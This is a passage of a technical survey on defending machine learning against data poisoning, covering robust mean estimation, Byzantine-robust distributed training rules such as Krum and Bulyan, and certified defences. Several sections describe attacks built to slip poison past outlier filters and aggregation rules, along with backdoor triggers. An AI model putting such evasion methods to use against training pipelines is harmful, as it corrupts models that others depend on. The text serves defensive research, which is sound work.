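None of these errors depends on the dimension. By contrast, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* that the coordinate-wise median, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean and the geometric median can all err by at least order √(εd) under bounded variance, which is about 22 in the example. Filtering takes more computation. In their comparison, the computation for m vectors grows as md for the coordinate-wise median and as εm²d³ for a standard filter, although faster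 filters exist.

Only the first row has a gap between the fast algorithms and the lower bound. Fast algorithms can close it if the adversary may only add vectors. If the adversary may also delete vectors, Diakonikolas and Kane cite evidence that, for a broad class of algorithms, any improvement would take more than polynomial time. The gap is small in practice, less than a factor of two at 5% corruption.

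The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. According to *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), filtering needs roughly d/ε² samples when the covariance is known, or 4 million in the example. If the covariance is unknown, the defender must first estimate it to know how much variance is suspicious, which takes roughly d²/ε² samples, or 40 billion. The paper reports that its algorithms scale to hundreds of dimensions.

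Like the trimmed mean, the filter needs an upper limit on ε. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* gives an estimator for normal data that achieves the error in the first row without knowing ε, as long as ε is below about 0.28. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) studies the best possible error when up to half the data is corrupted and the defender knows a set that contains the true mean.

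A defender can in principle achieve much smaller errors against a weaker adversary. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) considers an adversary who chooses the corruptions without knowing the random noise in the data. If the corrupted share is below some constant, the defender can make the error as small as they like by collecting enough samples. The number of samples needed depends on the shape of the noise. For normal noise, the paper's bound on this number grows exponentially with a power of the dimension, so the method would be useless with 10,000 coordinates.

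Another paper, *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026), proves that an accurate estimate of a mean must change somewhat when an adversary alters the sample. Part of the argument again uses two normal distributions that an adversary can make look alike. If an estimator is accurate for both, its output must change when the adversary turns a sample from one into a sample from the other. So no proof can guarantee that corruption leaves an accurate estimate of the mean exactly the same.

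### Sever: filtering gradients

A robust estimate of a mean can also make model training more robust. Each training example has a gradient, a vector that describes how the loss, a measure of error on that example, changes with each of the model's parameters. Ordinary training uses the average of these gradients to adjust the parameters, so poisoned examples harm the model by shifting that average.

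Running a robust estimator at every step of training is slow. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) instead trains the model as usual, then computes the gradient of every example. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, scores each example by its squared distance from the average gradient along that direction, and removes some of the highest scorers. It then retrains on the remaining examples and repeats the process until it finds nothing to remove.

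A simpler defence discards examples with a high loss. This can fail because a model trained on coordinated poison may fit the poison better than it fits the honest data, so the poisoned examples often have lower losses.

Sever's guarantee requires the honest gradients to have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, for all model parameters. With probability at least 90%, Sever then finds parameters at which the true average gradient is at most of order σ√ε, plus any error left by the training procedure. This bound does not depend on the number of parameters. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, a small gradient means that the loss is close to the lowest possible. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so a small gradient does not guarantee an accurate model.

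Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on spam classification with Enron emails. With 1% of the data corrupted, Sever's test error was 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other defences and 3% on clean data. When they predicted the activity of drug molecules with 10% of the data corrupted, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the others and 1.23 on clean data. Sever helped in both cases, but 1% corruption still more than doubled the spam filter's error. The experiments tested only particular attacks, so a stronger attack might do more damage.

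### When most of the data are false

The argument that limits breakdown points to one half also applies in many dimensions. If only 10% of the vectors are honest, the adversary can arrange the other 90% into nine clusters that look just like the honest cluster but have different centres, so no method can reliably give one correct answer. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) uses such clusters to explain why almost all statistical tasks become impossible under this much corruption.

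List-decodable estimation has a weaker goal, which is to return a short list of candidates, at least one of which must be close to the true mean. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant applied it to mean estimation in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016). They also considered a defender who has a few data points known to be uncorrupted, which can help to pick the right candidate from the list.

Filtering needs a change here because it cannot identify which of two large clusters is honest. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a multi-filter that splits the data into overlapping subsets, at least one of which is cleaner than the original, and repeats the process on each. The final list needs only about 1/α candidates, where α is the honest share of the data.

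The best candidate on the list is less accurate than an estimate from mostly honest data. If the list's size is polynomial in 1/α, where α is the honest share of the data, the smallest possible error is of order √(log(1/α)) for normal data and 1/√α for data with bounded variance. For α = 10% these are about 1.5 and 3.2, ignoring constants, and both grow without limit as α shrinks.

*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) shows that a longer list can reduce the error for normal data. For a candidate to fall within distance r of the true mean, the list may need a number of candidates exponential in log²(1/α)/r², where α is the honest share of the data. If the unknown constant in the exponent were 1 and 10% of the data were honest, the list would need about 200 candidates for r = 1 and 1.6 billion for r = 0.5. Lists this long are of little use unless the defender has a way to choose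 among the candidates.

### If the honest data are not well behaved

All these accuracy guarantees assume that the honest data follow a well-behaved distribution. For filtering, Diakonikolas and Kane express this as a stability condition, which requires the mean and variance in every direction to stay close to their true values after any fraction ε of the honest vectors is removed. Large samples from the distributions in the table above are very likely to satisfy this condition.

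Real data may not satisfy the assumption that a filter makes about honest data. Suppose 3% of the honest emails in a training set are in a different language from the rest. These emails may all differ from the others in the same direction, as coordinated poison does. A filter may then remove them and leave a model that works badly for people who write in that language. The defender cannot check the assumption on the honest data alone, because they do not know which data are honest. Diakonikolas and Kane note that, when training a model without such an assumption, a few honest examples could determine most of the loss, and telling them apart from corrupted ones could be computationally intractable.

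Whenever fewer than half of the vectors are false, each coordinate of the coordinate-wise median stays within the range of the honest values for that coordinate, as in one dimension. But the resulting vector may be unlike any honest one. For example, three honest vectors might assign probabilities to three possible answers as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which is not a probability distribution, even though none of the vectors was corrupted.

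## How many dishonest machines can distributed training tolerate?

No algorithm can guarantee a good model if half or more of the machines are dishonest, and the best-known methods tolerate between a quarter and a half. The limit is lower when the honest machines hold different kinds of data.

Distributed training splits the work of training one model among many machines. It usually proceeds in rounds:

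1. A central server sends the current parameters to all n machines.
2. Each machine computes the gradient of the loss on its own data and sends it back.
3. The server combines the n gradients into one vector.
4. The server moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction to that vector.

The machines may all be in one data centre. In federated learning, they may be strangers' phones, and the training data never leave them. Up to f of the n machines may be Byzantine, either because their hardware is faulty or because an attacker controls them. The theory usually assumes the worst case, in which the Byzantine machines know the honest gradients and the server's method, and cooperate with each other. It also assumes that the server is honest.

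In step 3, the server normally averages the gradients. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that a single Byzantine machine can then make the average equal any vector U by sending n × U minus the sum of the other gradients.

Suppose a model has two parameters and six honest machines send the gradients A (0, 5), B (2, 2), C (3, 6), D (5, 3), E (6, 8) and F (8, 0). Their average is (4, 4). If a seventh machine sends (−52, −52), the average becomes (−4, −4), and the server moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

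### Krum

The server could instead pick the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This tolerates one Byzantine machine but not two. If there are two, one can send a vector so distant that it pulls the average of all the vectors far from the honest gradients. The other can send that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance.

Blanchard and colleagues propose a rule called Krum, which ignores distant vectors. The server adds up the squared distances from each gradient to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and uses the gradient with the lowest total. With seven machines and f = 1, each gradient has four neighbours. C's neighbours are A, D, E and B, at squared distances of 10, 13, 13 and 17, so C scores 53. The next lowest score is 67, for D, and the false vector scores more than 24,000. Krum therefore returns C, which is (3, 6).

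A false vector can be selected only if it is close to several honest ones, because at most f − 1 of its neighbours can also be false. The proof requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, which allows up to 48 Byzantine machines out of 100.

The proof also requires the true gradient to be long compared with the noise, which is the typical distance between an honest machine's gradient and the true one. With 10 Byzantine machines out of 100, the true gradient must be about 21 times as long as the noise. The true gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so this condition eventually fails. Larger batches postpone the failure, since averaging over b examples divides the noise by √b.

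Krum also discards every gradient but one. A variant called MultiKrum averages the m gradients with the lowest scores. With m = 6, it averages the six honest gradients in the example and returns exactly (4, 4).

### Medians and trimmed means of gradients

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses the median or the trimmed mean of each coordinate separately. In the example, the first coordinates are −52, 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, with a median of 3. The second coordinates are the same numbers in a different order, so the coordinate-wise median is (3, 3). The trimmed mean, which drops the lowest and highest number in each coordinate and averages the rest, is (3.2, 3.2).

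Yin and colleagues also worked out how accurate the trained model can be. They write m for the number of machines, n for the number of training examples on each machine, and α for the share of machines that are Byzantine. (In the rest of this section, n is the number of machines.) They assume that all examples come from the same distribution and that the expected loss is strongly convex, which means it curves upwards in every direction like a bowl. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the distance between the trained parameters and the best ones is then at most of order:

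- α/√n + 1/√(nm) for the trimmed mean
- α/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n for the median

The term α/√n is the error due to the Byzantine machines. Unlike the corruption errors in the earlier sections, it shrinks with more data per machine. When each honest machine averages over more examples, the honest gradients lie closer together, so false gradients cannot move the median or trimmed mean as far. Adding more machines doesn't reduce this term if the Byzantine share stays the same.

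The term 1/√(nm) is the ordinary sampling error for nm examples. Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the sum of these two terms by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

The extra 1/n term is the median's error on skewed gradients. As in median-of-means, this error shrinks as each machine averages over more examples. With 100 machines, 10,000 examples on each and 10% of the machines Byzantine, the three terms are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0001, so the extra term hardly matters. With 10,000 phones, 100 examples on each and 1% of the phones Byzantine, they are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.01, so the extra term dominates.

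However, the median works under weaker assumptions. It needs only a limit on the variance and skewness of the gradients, while the trimmed mean needs extreme values to be rare. Trimming also requires an upper limit on α.

These formulas leave out the number of parameters, d. The full bound for the trimmed mean grows in proportion to d, and the theorem for the median requires more than about 4d machines, so neither is much use for a neural network with millions of parameters.

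The rules can still work where the theory gives weak guarantees or none. Yin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 40 machines. They replaced every label y with 9 − y on two of the machines. Plain averaging then reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 87.2% for the median and 86.9% for the trimmed mean. Averaging without Byzantine machines reached 88.0%.

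Sending gradients back and forth in every round is slow. Yin and colleagues also let each machine train its own model to completion, then took the coordinate-wise median of the models' parameters. For quadratic losses, this single exchange achieves the same error rate as the median of gradients. *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2021) uses one machine's data for most of the optimisation and corrects the result with the median or trimmed mean of all the machines' gradients. This method has similar error rates and needs fewer rounds, but that one machine must be honest.

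### Bulyan

Krum scores a gradient by its distance from the others, so it can accept one with a large error in a single coordinate. Suppose a model has a million parameters and the honest gradients typically err by 1 in each, which puts them about 1,000 away from the true gradient. A false gradient that errs by several hundred in one coordinate and matches the true gradient in the rest is still closer to it than the honest gradients are.

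*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) uses this weakness to build an attack and proposes a defence called Bulyan, which has two steps:

1. Run Krum, set the chosen gradient aside, and repeat with the remaining gradients until n − 2f have been set aside.
2. In each coordinate, find the median of the chosen gradients and average the n − 4f values closest to it.

In the example, the first step chooses C, D, B, A and E, if ties go to the earlier letter. Their first coordinates are 0, 2, 3, 5 and 6. The median is 3, and the three values closest to it are 2, 3 and 5, which average 3.3. The same calculation gives 4.7 for the second coordinate.

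If σ is the typical distance of an honest gradient from the true one in a model with d parameters, Bulyan limits the error in each coordinate to order σ/√d. This is about the size of a typical honest machine's error in one coordinate, which is 1 in the example with a million parameters. However, Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 machines to tolerate f Byzantine ones, so it tolerates at most 24 out of 100.

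### Small deviations that add up

A false gradient doesn't have to look unusual. Suppose the seventh machine sends (1, 4) instead of (−52, −52). This is closer to the honest average of (4, 4) than three of the six honest gradients are. Its Krum score of 32 is the lowest, and the next lowest is 44, so Krum selects it. MultiKrum keeps it and drops the honest gradient F.

The table gives the distance between each rule's result and the honest average.

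| Rule | Seventh machine sends (−52, −52) | Seventh machine sends (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 11.3 | 0.4 |
| Krum | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| MultiKrum, m = 6 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Bulyan | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Every robust rule does worse than the plain average against the inconspicuous vector. The robust rules have errors even without an attack because honest gradients vary, and an attacker can exploit that variation.

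One such error does little harm, but the attacker can push in the same direction in every round, and training can take thousands of rounds. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, found that such an attack substantially lowered the accuracy of all the robust rules they tried on CIFAR-10.

They also prove that a server cannot avoid the problem if it treats each round separately. Let δ be the Byzantine share of the machines, σ² the variance of an honest machine's gradient, and μ the minimum curvature of the loss. Any method that ignores which machine sent which gradient in earlier rounds will, on some training task, end with a loss that exceeds the minimum by at least order δσ²/μ, however long training lasts. This limit applies to Krum, Bulyan, and coordinate-wise medians and trimmed means.

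### Momentum and clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues therefore have each honest machine send its momentum, a running average of its gradients. In each round, the new momentum is β times the old momentum plus (1 − β) times the current gradient. With β = 0.9 and independent noise in each round, the momentum has only about 23% of the standard deviation of a single gradient. An attacker's steady push does not average out, so it has to be about four times smaller to stay equally well hidden.

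This works only if the same machines are Byzantine throughout training. If the Byzantine machines can change from round to round, the lower bound of order δσ²/μ applies to every algorithm.

Karimireddy and colleagues also introduce a new aggregation rule, centred clipping. The server starts from a centre, such as the result of the previous round, and subtracts it from each machine's vector. It shortens any difference longer than a chosen limit τ to length τ, then moves the centre by the average of the differences. A Byzantine machine can shift the result by at most τ/n each time the server does this, however large a vector it sends. Huber's estimator limits the influence of distant points in a similar way. A larger τ gives the attacker more influence, but if τ is too small, the server also shortens many of the differences from honest machines.

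In their analysis, momentum works with any aggregation rule whose error is small relative to the variation among the vectors from honest machines. Clipping is one such rule, and it takes far less computation than comparing every pair of machines.

### The robustness coefficient

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) defines a robustness coefficient κ to compare aggregation rules. A rule has coefficient κ if, for every choice of n − f of the n vectors, the squared distance between the rule's output and the mean of the chosen vectors is at most κ times their variance. The variance here is the average squared distance of the chosen vectors from their mean. The condition must hold for every choice because the server does not know which n − f machines are honest.

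No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). Suppose six of seven machines send 0, one sends 1, and at most one is Byzantine. The honest average is 0 if the machine that sent 1 is Byzantine, and 1/6 if one of the others is. The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so any answer is off by at least 1/12 in one of them.

In the first case, the honest variance is zero, so a rule with a finite coefficient must return 0. In the second case, returning 0 gives a squared error of 1/36, and the honest variance is 5/36. The ratio of squared error to variance is 1/5, which equals f/(n − 2f) for n = 7 and f = 1.

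As the Byzantine share shrinks, this lower bound approaches zero, and so does the trimmed mean's coefficient. The coefficients of Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median do not, because these rules can return something other than the average even when every machine is honest.

*Fixing by Mixing* reduces the coefficients of these rules with a preliminary step called nearest neighbour mixing. The server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, including itself, and then applies the rule. If the original coefficient is κ, the new one is at most 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1).

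This is a large improvement when f is small. With one Byzantine machine out of 100, the best known upper bound for Krum falls from 5.9 to 0.56. With 10 Byzantine machines, however, the new bound is slightly higher than the old one, 6.7 instead of 6.6, because of the factor of 8.

In experiments, mixing helps even with a larger Byzantine share. The paper tests it on MNIST with 17 machines, four of them Byzantine, and very different data on each honest machine. The table gives the lowest accuracy across five attacks. Plain averaging reached 98.0% without an attack.

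| Rule | Alone | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 27.5% | 79.0% |

Krum alone did no better than random guessing among ten digits. A sixth attack might lower any of these figures.

### When honest machines hold different data

When all the machines' data comes from the same distribution, honest gradients differ only because of sampling noise, which larger batches reduce. But if one phone's owner writes in Finnish and another's in Thai, the phones' gradients differ however much data each holds. The server may therefore be unable to tell an honest machine with unusual data from a Byzantine one.

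Robust rules can fail even without an attack. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on digits where half of the examples belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. Most gradients came from the two most common classes, so the median and similar rules favoured those gradients, and the model learned only those two of the ten classes.

Suppose the variance among honest machines' full gradients is at most G² at every setting of the parameters. Training aims for a point where the average honest gradient is zero. For any algorithm that tolerates f Byzantine machines, there are problems on which the squared length of this gradient is still of order (f/n) × G² when training ends. This is the example with the six zeros, with gradients in place of numbers. With an aggregation rule of coefficient κ, the squared length is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks with the number of rounds.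 Rules with κ proportional to f/n, including those with mixing, therefore achieve the best possible order of error.

A fixed limit G² on the variance of honest machines' gradients is often unrealistic. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) give an example of ordinary linear regression with a single parameter θ, where one machine's gradient is θ and the other's is 0. The variance is θ²/4, which has no upper limit. They instead allow the variance to be as large as G² + B² times the squared length of the average honest gradient, where B measures how quickly the variance can grow with that gradient.

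Under this condition, the Byzantine share must be below 1/(2 + B²) instead of one half. That is one third for B = 1 and one sixth for B = 2. Below this limit, there are still strongly convex problems on which any algorithm's final loss exceeds the minimum by at least

G²/(8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f),

where μ is again the minimum curvature of the loss. With 100 machines and B = 2, the second factor is 0.25 for 10 Byzantine machines and 4 for 16. A seventeenth would exceed the limit of one sixth, and the error could then be arbitrarily large.

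### Recent work on MultiKrum and Bulyan

Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum to Krum because it performs better in tests, but for years nobody had proved that it was robust. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof. It defines a rule's robustness coefficient as the smallest κ for which the robustness guarantee holds, then proves upper and lower bounds on it. Its scores count one more neighbour than those in the 2017 paper. For 100 machines, 10 of them Byzantine, its formulas give the following ranges for the coefficient.

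| Rule | Coefficient is at least | Coefficient is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.125 | – |
| Krum, earlier bounds | 0.125 | 6.75 |
| Krum, 2026 bounds | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| MultiKrum, m = 90 | 0.5 | 2.62 |

The worst-case squared error is proportional to the coefficient, so Krum's guarantee allows about two and a half times as much squared error as MultiKrum's here. But when fewer than a third of the machines are Byzantine, the coefficient of MultiKrum with m = n − f is at least four times the lower bound for all rules, so MultiKrum cannot be optimal by this measure if that bound is attainable.

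*Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025) modifies how Bulyan compares gradients. One version treats each layer of the network separately, since differences in a large layer can otherwise mask those in a small one. Another compares only the directions of gradients.

### What the theorems guarantee

These theorems assume a limit on the number of corrupted machines, not corrupted examples. If 250 poisoned documents are spread over 250 of 400 machines, more than half of the machines compute their gradients partly from poisoned text. If each of these machines counts as Byzantine, the theorems guarantee nothing, even though each gradient may have changed very little.

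When the conditions hold, training converges to a model close to one that honest training could have produced. For strongly convex losses, this means the parameters or the loss are close to the best possible. For neural networks, it usually means only that the average gradient across the honest machines is small.

The theorems don't guarantee the model's answer to any particular input, so a nearby model can still answer differently. Suppose a spam filter blocks messages that score above zero, and honest training would give one message a score of −0.02. If the Byzantine machines can raise that score by 0.05, they can get the message blocked, though the filter's average loss may hardly change.

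## What did the first certified defences against poisoning promise?

The first certified defences against poisoning offered different guarantees. A 2017 certificate puts an upper bound on a classifier's average loss. A 2019 certificate bounds how much poisoned examples can change the probability of a bad outcome. A 2020 certificate guarantees that an individual prediction stays the same if an attacker flips no more than a certain number of training labels.

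### Removing outliers

Steinhardt and colleagues, who published the 2017 certificate, study a defender who discards outliers and trains a classifier on the rest. With two classes, the defender first computes each class's centroid, the average of its examples. The defender then keeps an example only if it lies within a certain distance of its own class's centroid and is not too far from that centroid along the line joining the two centroids. All possible examples that meet both conditions form the feasible set.

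The attacker knows this and adds poisoned examples. Only those inside the feasible set have any effect, and the harm they can do is limited. Suppose a reference model has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 1.5 on any example in the feasible set. If the attacker adds poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data, the reference model's total loss per clean example is at most 0.03 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.075.

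The defender trains by minimising the total loss, so the trained model's total loss cannot exceed the reference model's. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean examples alone is also at most 0.075. Steinhardt and colleagues use the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so the trained model misclassifies at most 7.5% of the clean examples.

Any reference model gives a valid limit, so an algorithm can search for a low one by simulating a contest between an attacker and a learner. In each round, the attacker picks the feasible example with the highest loss under the current model, and the learner adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the clean data and that example. The lowest limit found is the certificate. The examples the attacker picked also form a real attack, which shows how much loss poisoning can cause. If the loss is convex and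 the attacker cannot influence the feasible set, the gap between the certificate and the loss from this attack shrinks as the data set grows.

The certificate assumes that test data resemble the clean training data and that discarding clean outliers does little harm. Calculating it also requires the clean data, which a defender under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend the certificate for testing a defence on known data sets before deployment, and do not claim that it guarantees the performance of a deployed system.

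The first experiments assumed a defender who knows the true centroid of each class. The tasks were to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, with 13,007 training examples, and dogs from fish, with 1,800. Even with 30% poison, the certificates guaranteed a test error of at most 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals. None of the attacks tested raised the error above 4%.

The same defence did badly on IMDB, a set of 25,000 reviews labelled as positive or negative. Adding 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%. The classifier's input was which of 89,527 words each review contained, and most of these words have little to do with sentiment. An attacker can therefore vary a review in many ways without leaving the feasible set. The centroids of the two classes are also close together, so the tests exclude little.

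A real defender has to estimate the centroids from data that may be poisoned, and the centroids are ordinary means, which bad data can easily shift. The digits and animals were still safe with up to 5% poison, but with 30% the attacker could move a centroid and so change the direction of the line that the second test uses. This let in poison that the true centroids would have excluded, and the error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and 22% on the animals.

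### Attacks that pass the filters

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks designed to get past five kinds of outlier removal. These attacks raised test error from 3% to 24% on Enron spam and from 12% to 29% on IMDB by adding 3% poisoned data.

One of their methods is to put many poisoned examples in the same place. A filter that discards examples far from their nearest neighbours then keeps the poisoned ones, because they are close to each other. For common linear classifiers with two classes, an attacker needs only two distinct poisoned examples, repeated many times.

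In another method, the attacker first chooses a model that does badly on test data but fits the training data fairly well, then searches for poisoned examples that would make the defender learn something close to it. A filter that discards examples with high losses tends to keep these, as it does the coordinated poison that Sever was designed to catch. One version of this attack took 27 seconds to reach a 17% error on Enron.

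The attacks had little effect on the 1s and 7s, which is consistent with the 2017 certificate. So the certificate was a useful guide to which data sets outlier removal could protect. The filters protected text much less, even though they had seemed to work against earlier attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

### Smoothing over training labels

A limit on average error does not protect any particular person, which matters if a classifier helps decide who gets a loan or parole. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each prediction separately. They say no earlier defence had done this for any type of poisoning. Their guarantee allows for an attacker who flips a different set of training labels for each test input.

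Researchers had already used randomised smoothing against evasion. In that setting, the defender adds random noise to an input and returns the most likely prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues add the noise to the training labels instead:

1. Flip each training label independently with probability q.
2. Train a classifier on the noisy labels and use it to classify the test input.
3. Return the prediction that is most likely over all possible random flips.

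Suppose a spam filter uses q = 10%, and a classifier trained this way calls a certain message legitimate with probability 99%. If an attacker flips one training label, the probability that the noisy version of that label has the attacker's chosen value rises from 10% to 90%. Any particular set of noisy labels therefore becomes at most nine times as likely, so the probability of "spam" rises from 1% to at most 9%. A second flip could raise it to 81%, so the certified radius is one flip.

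More noise makes each flip less powerful. With q = 30%, a flip multiplies probabilities by at most 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If "legitimate" still has a probability of 99%, four flips raise the probability of "spam" to at most 30%, but the bound for five is 69%, so this method certifies only four. An exact calculation certifies seven, because the probability of a set of noisy labels grows by the full factor only if the set matches the attacker's choice for every flipped label. But noise also makes the classifiers less reliable. If it lowers the probability of "legitimate" to 80%, the radius falls to one flip.

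Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a simple formula. They measure how much r flips change the distribution of noisy labels by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which here equals r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q). If the most likely prediction has probability p, no attack with r flips can change it as long as

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

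For q = 30% and p = 99%, the formula certifies four flips. They report that the exact calculation typically certifies about twice as many, but it can take a lot of computation.

Estimating p by sampling would mean training many classifiers, and the estimate could be wrong. To avoid this, Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier fitted by least squares to a fixed set of features. Its output for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that do not depend on those labels. They can therefore calculate a lower bound on p without sampling, so the certificate is not subject to chance. The computation needed for each prediction grows only linearly with the number of training examples.

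The proof requires that the training labels do not influence the features. For the 1s and 7s, Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore learned features from the other eight digits. For the dogs and fish, they used a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with every image of a dog or fish removed.

Without a defence, an attacker could change the prediction for more than 99% of the dog and fish test images with at most 23 flips each. With smoothing, certified accuracy at 23 flips was 81.3%. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips (a symmetric difference of 350) and stayed above the 10% of random guessing up to 427 flips. On the 1s and 7s, the smoothed classifier's accuracy without an attack was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended classifier.

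The dog and fish result used a q of only 0.01%, so the noise flips fewer than one of the 1,800 labels on average. Each adversarial flip can then multiply probabilities by almost 10,000. The formula certifies 23 flips only if the losing label has a probability below 10^(−184), which no realistic amount of sampling could establish. The method can prove this bound because the losing label wins only if the noise flips many labels at once.

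This certificate does not hold if an attacker adds even one new example, and it depends on a simple classifier with good features from another source. It was soon surpassed by Deep Partition Aggregation, which takes a vote among models trained on separate shards of the data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to hide whether a data set includes any particular person's data. A learning algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Here ε is a privacy setting, not the corrupted share it stood for in earlier sections. Developers can make an algorithm differentially private by adding random noise to the training objective or to the finished model's parameters.

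Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove that differential privacy also limits poisoning. Changing one example multiplies a probability by at most e^ε, so changing k examples, one at a time, multiplies it by at most e^(kε). The attacker may alter, add or delete examples.

Suppose a private spam filter trained on clean data has a 1% chance of misclassifying a particular message. The table gives the theorem's upper bound on that chance after poisoning.

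| Poisoned examples | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1.03% | 1.3% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.7% | No useful limit |
| 40 | 1.5% | 55% | No useful limit |
| 250 | 12% | No useful limit | No useful limit |

The guarantee weakens quickly because the limit grows exponentially with the number of poisoned examples. A smaller ε slows this growth but requires more noise, which tends to make the model less accurate. To multiply a probability by τ, an attacker needs at least ln(τ)/ε poisoned examples. At ε = 0.1, raising the chance of an error from 1% to over 50% takes at least 40 poisoned examples.

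Many private algorithms meet only a weaker definition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, under which each changed example can add a further δ to the probability. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, this adds about half a percentage point to the limit after 39 changes. Because of δ, poisoning can also produce outcomes that are impossible on clean data.

The theorem limits probabilities and expected costs over the random noise in training, but it does not guarantee that a prediction stays the same. With ten poisoned examples and ε = 0.1, a single trained filter may still have a 2.7% chance of getting the message wrong. A defender can certify an unchanging prediction by returning the most likely prediction over many possible training runs, as in label smoothing. Randomly flipping labels is itself a form of differential privacy that covers only the labels, and the factor of nine at q = 10% corresponds to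 ε = 2.2.

Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners and found that more poison did more damage. In one test, they trained a learner on the records of 310 orthopaedic patients, with ε = 0.1. Poisoning up to 100 records made it favour "normal" for a cluster of ten patients with abnormal vertebrae. The attacker's expected cost measures how far the model is from the attacker's goal. Under the theorem, poisoning 100 records can reduce this cost by a factor of at most about 22,000. The attacks fell far short of the theoretical limit, which may mean that the learners are more robust than the theorem guarantees or that better attacks exist.

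### How the three compare

| | Outlier removal | Label smoothing | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack covered | Added examples | Flipped labels | Any change to a limited number of examples |
| Guarantee | Limit on average loss | One prediction stays the same | Limit on changes in probabilities and expected costs |
| Main assumptions | Convex loss, new inputs similar to the clean data, and little effect from discarding clean outliers | Features that do not depend on the training labels | Noise in training that meets the privacy definition |
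| Main cost | Some clean data lost, and weak protection on text | A simple classifier and some loss of accuracy | Noisier models, and protection that fades exponentially |

The outlier certificate assumes a relationship between the test data and the training data. The other two hold for any data, although the label certificate is often zero when the features are poor.

### Where these approaches stand now

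In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) write that voting among many models has become the most popular way to achieve provable robustness against poisoning. They group the 2017 certificate with defences for specific learning algorithms. Later work of this kind certifies the training process itself. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) does this for an attacker who knows the model's architecture, starting parameters, data and training settings.

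*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims to provide the first general framework that is both sound and complete for standard, unmodified training. A sound framework never certifies something that an attack within the budget could change, and a complete one certifies everything that is robust. The framework solves an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such problems can take exponential time in the worst case, so large neural networks are difficult to certify this way.

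Smoothing now covers more than labels. Rose and Oprea combine random sampling of the training set with noise in the inputs, the labels and the test input. A defender can set separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the change to each example's input, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. The last limit covers backdoor triggers. Their framework includes several earlier certificates as special cases, but it covers only attackers who replace examples, not those who insert or delete them.

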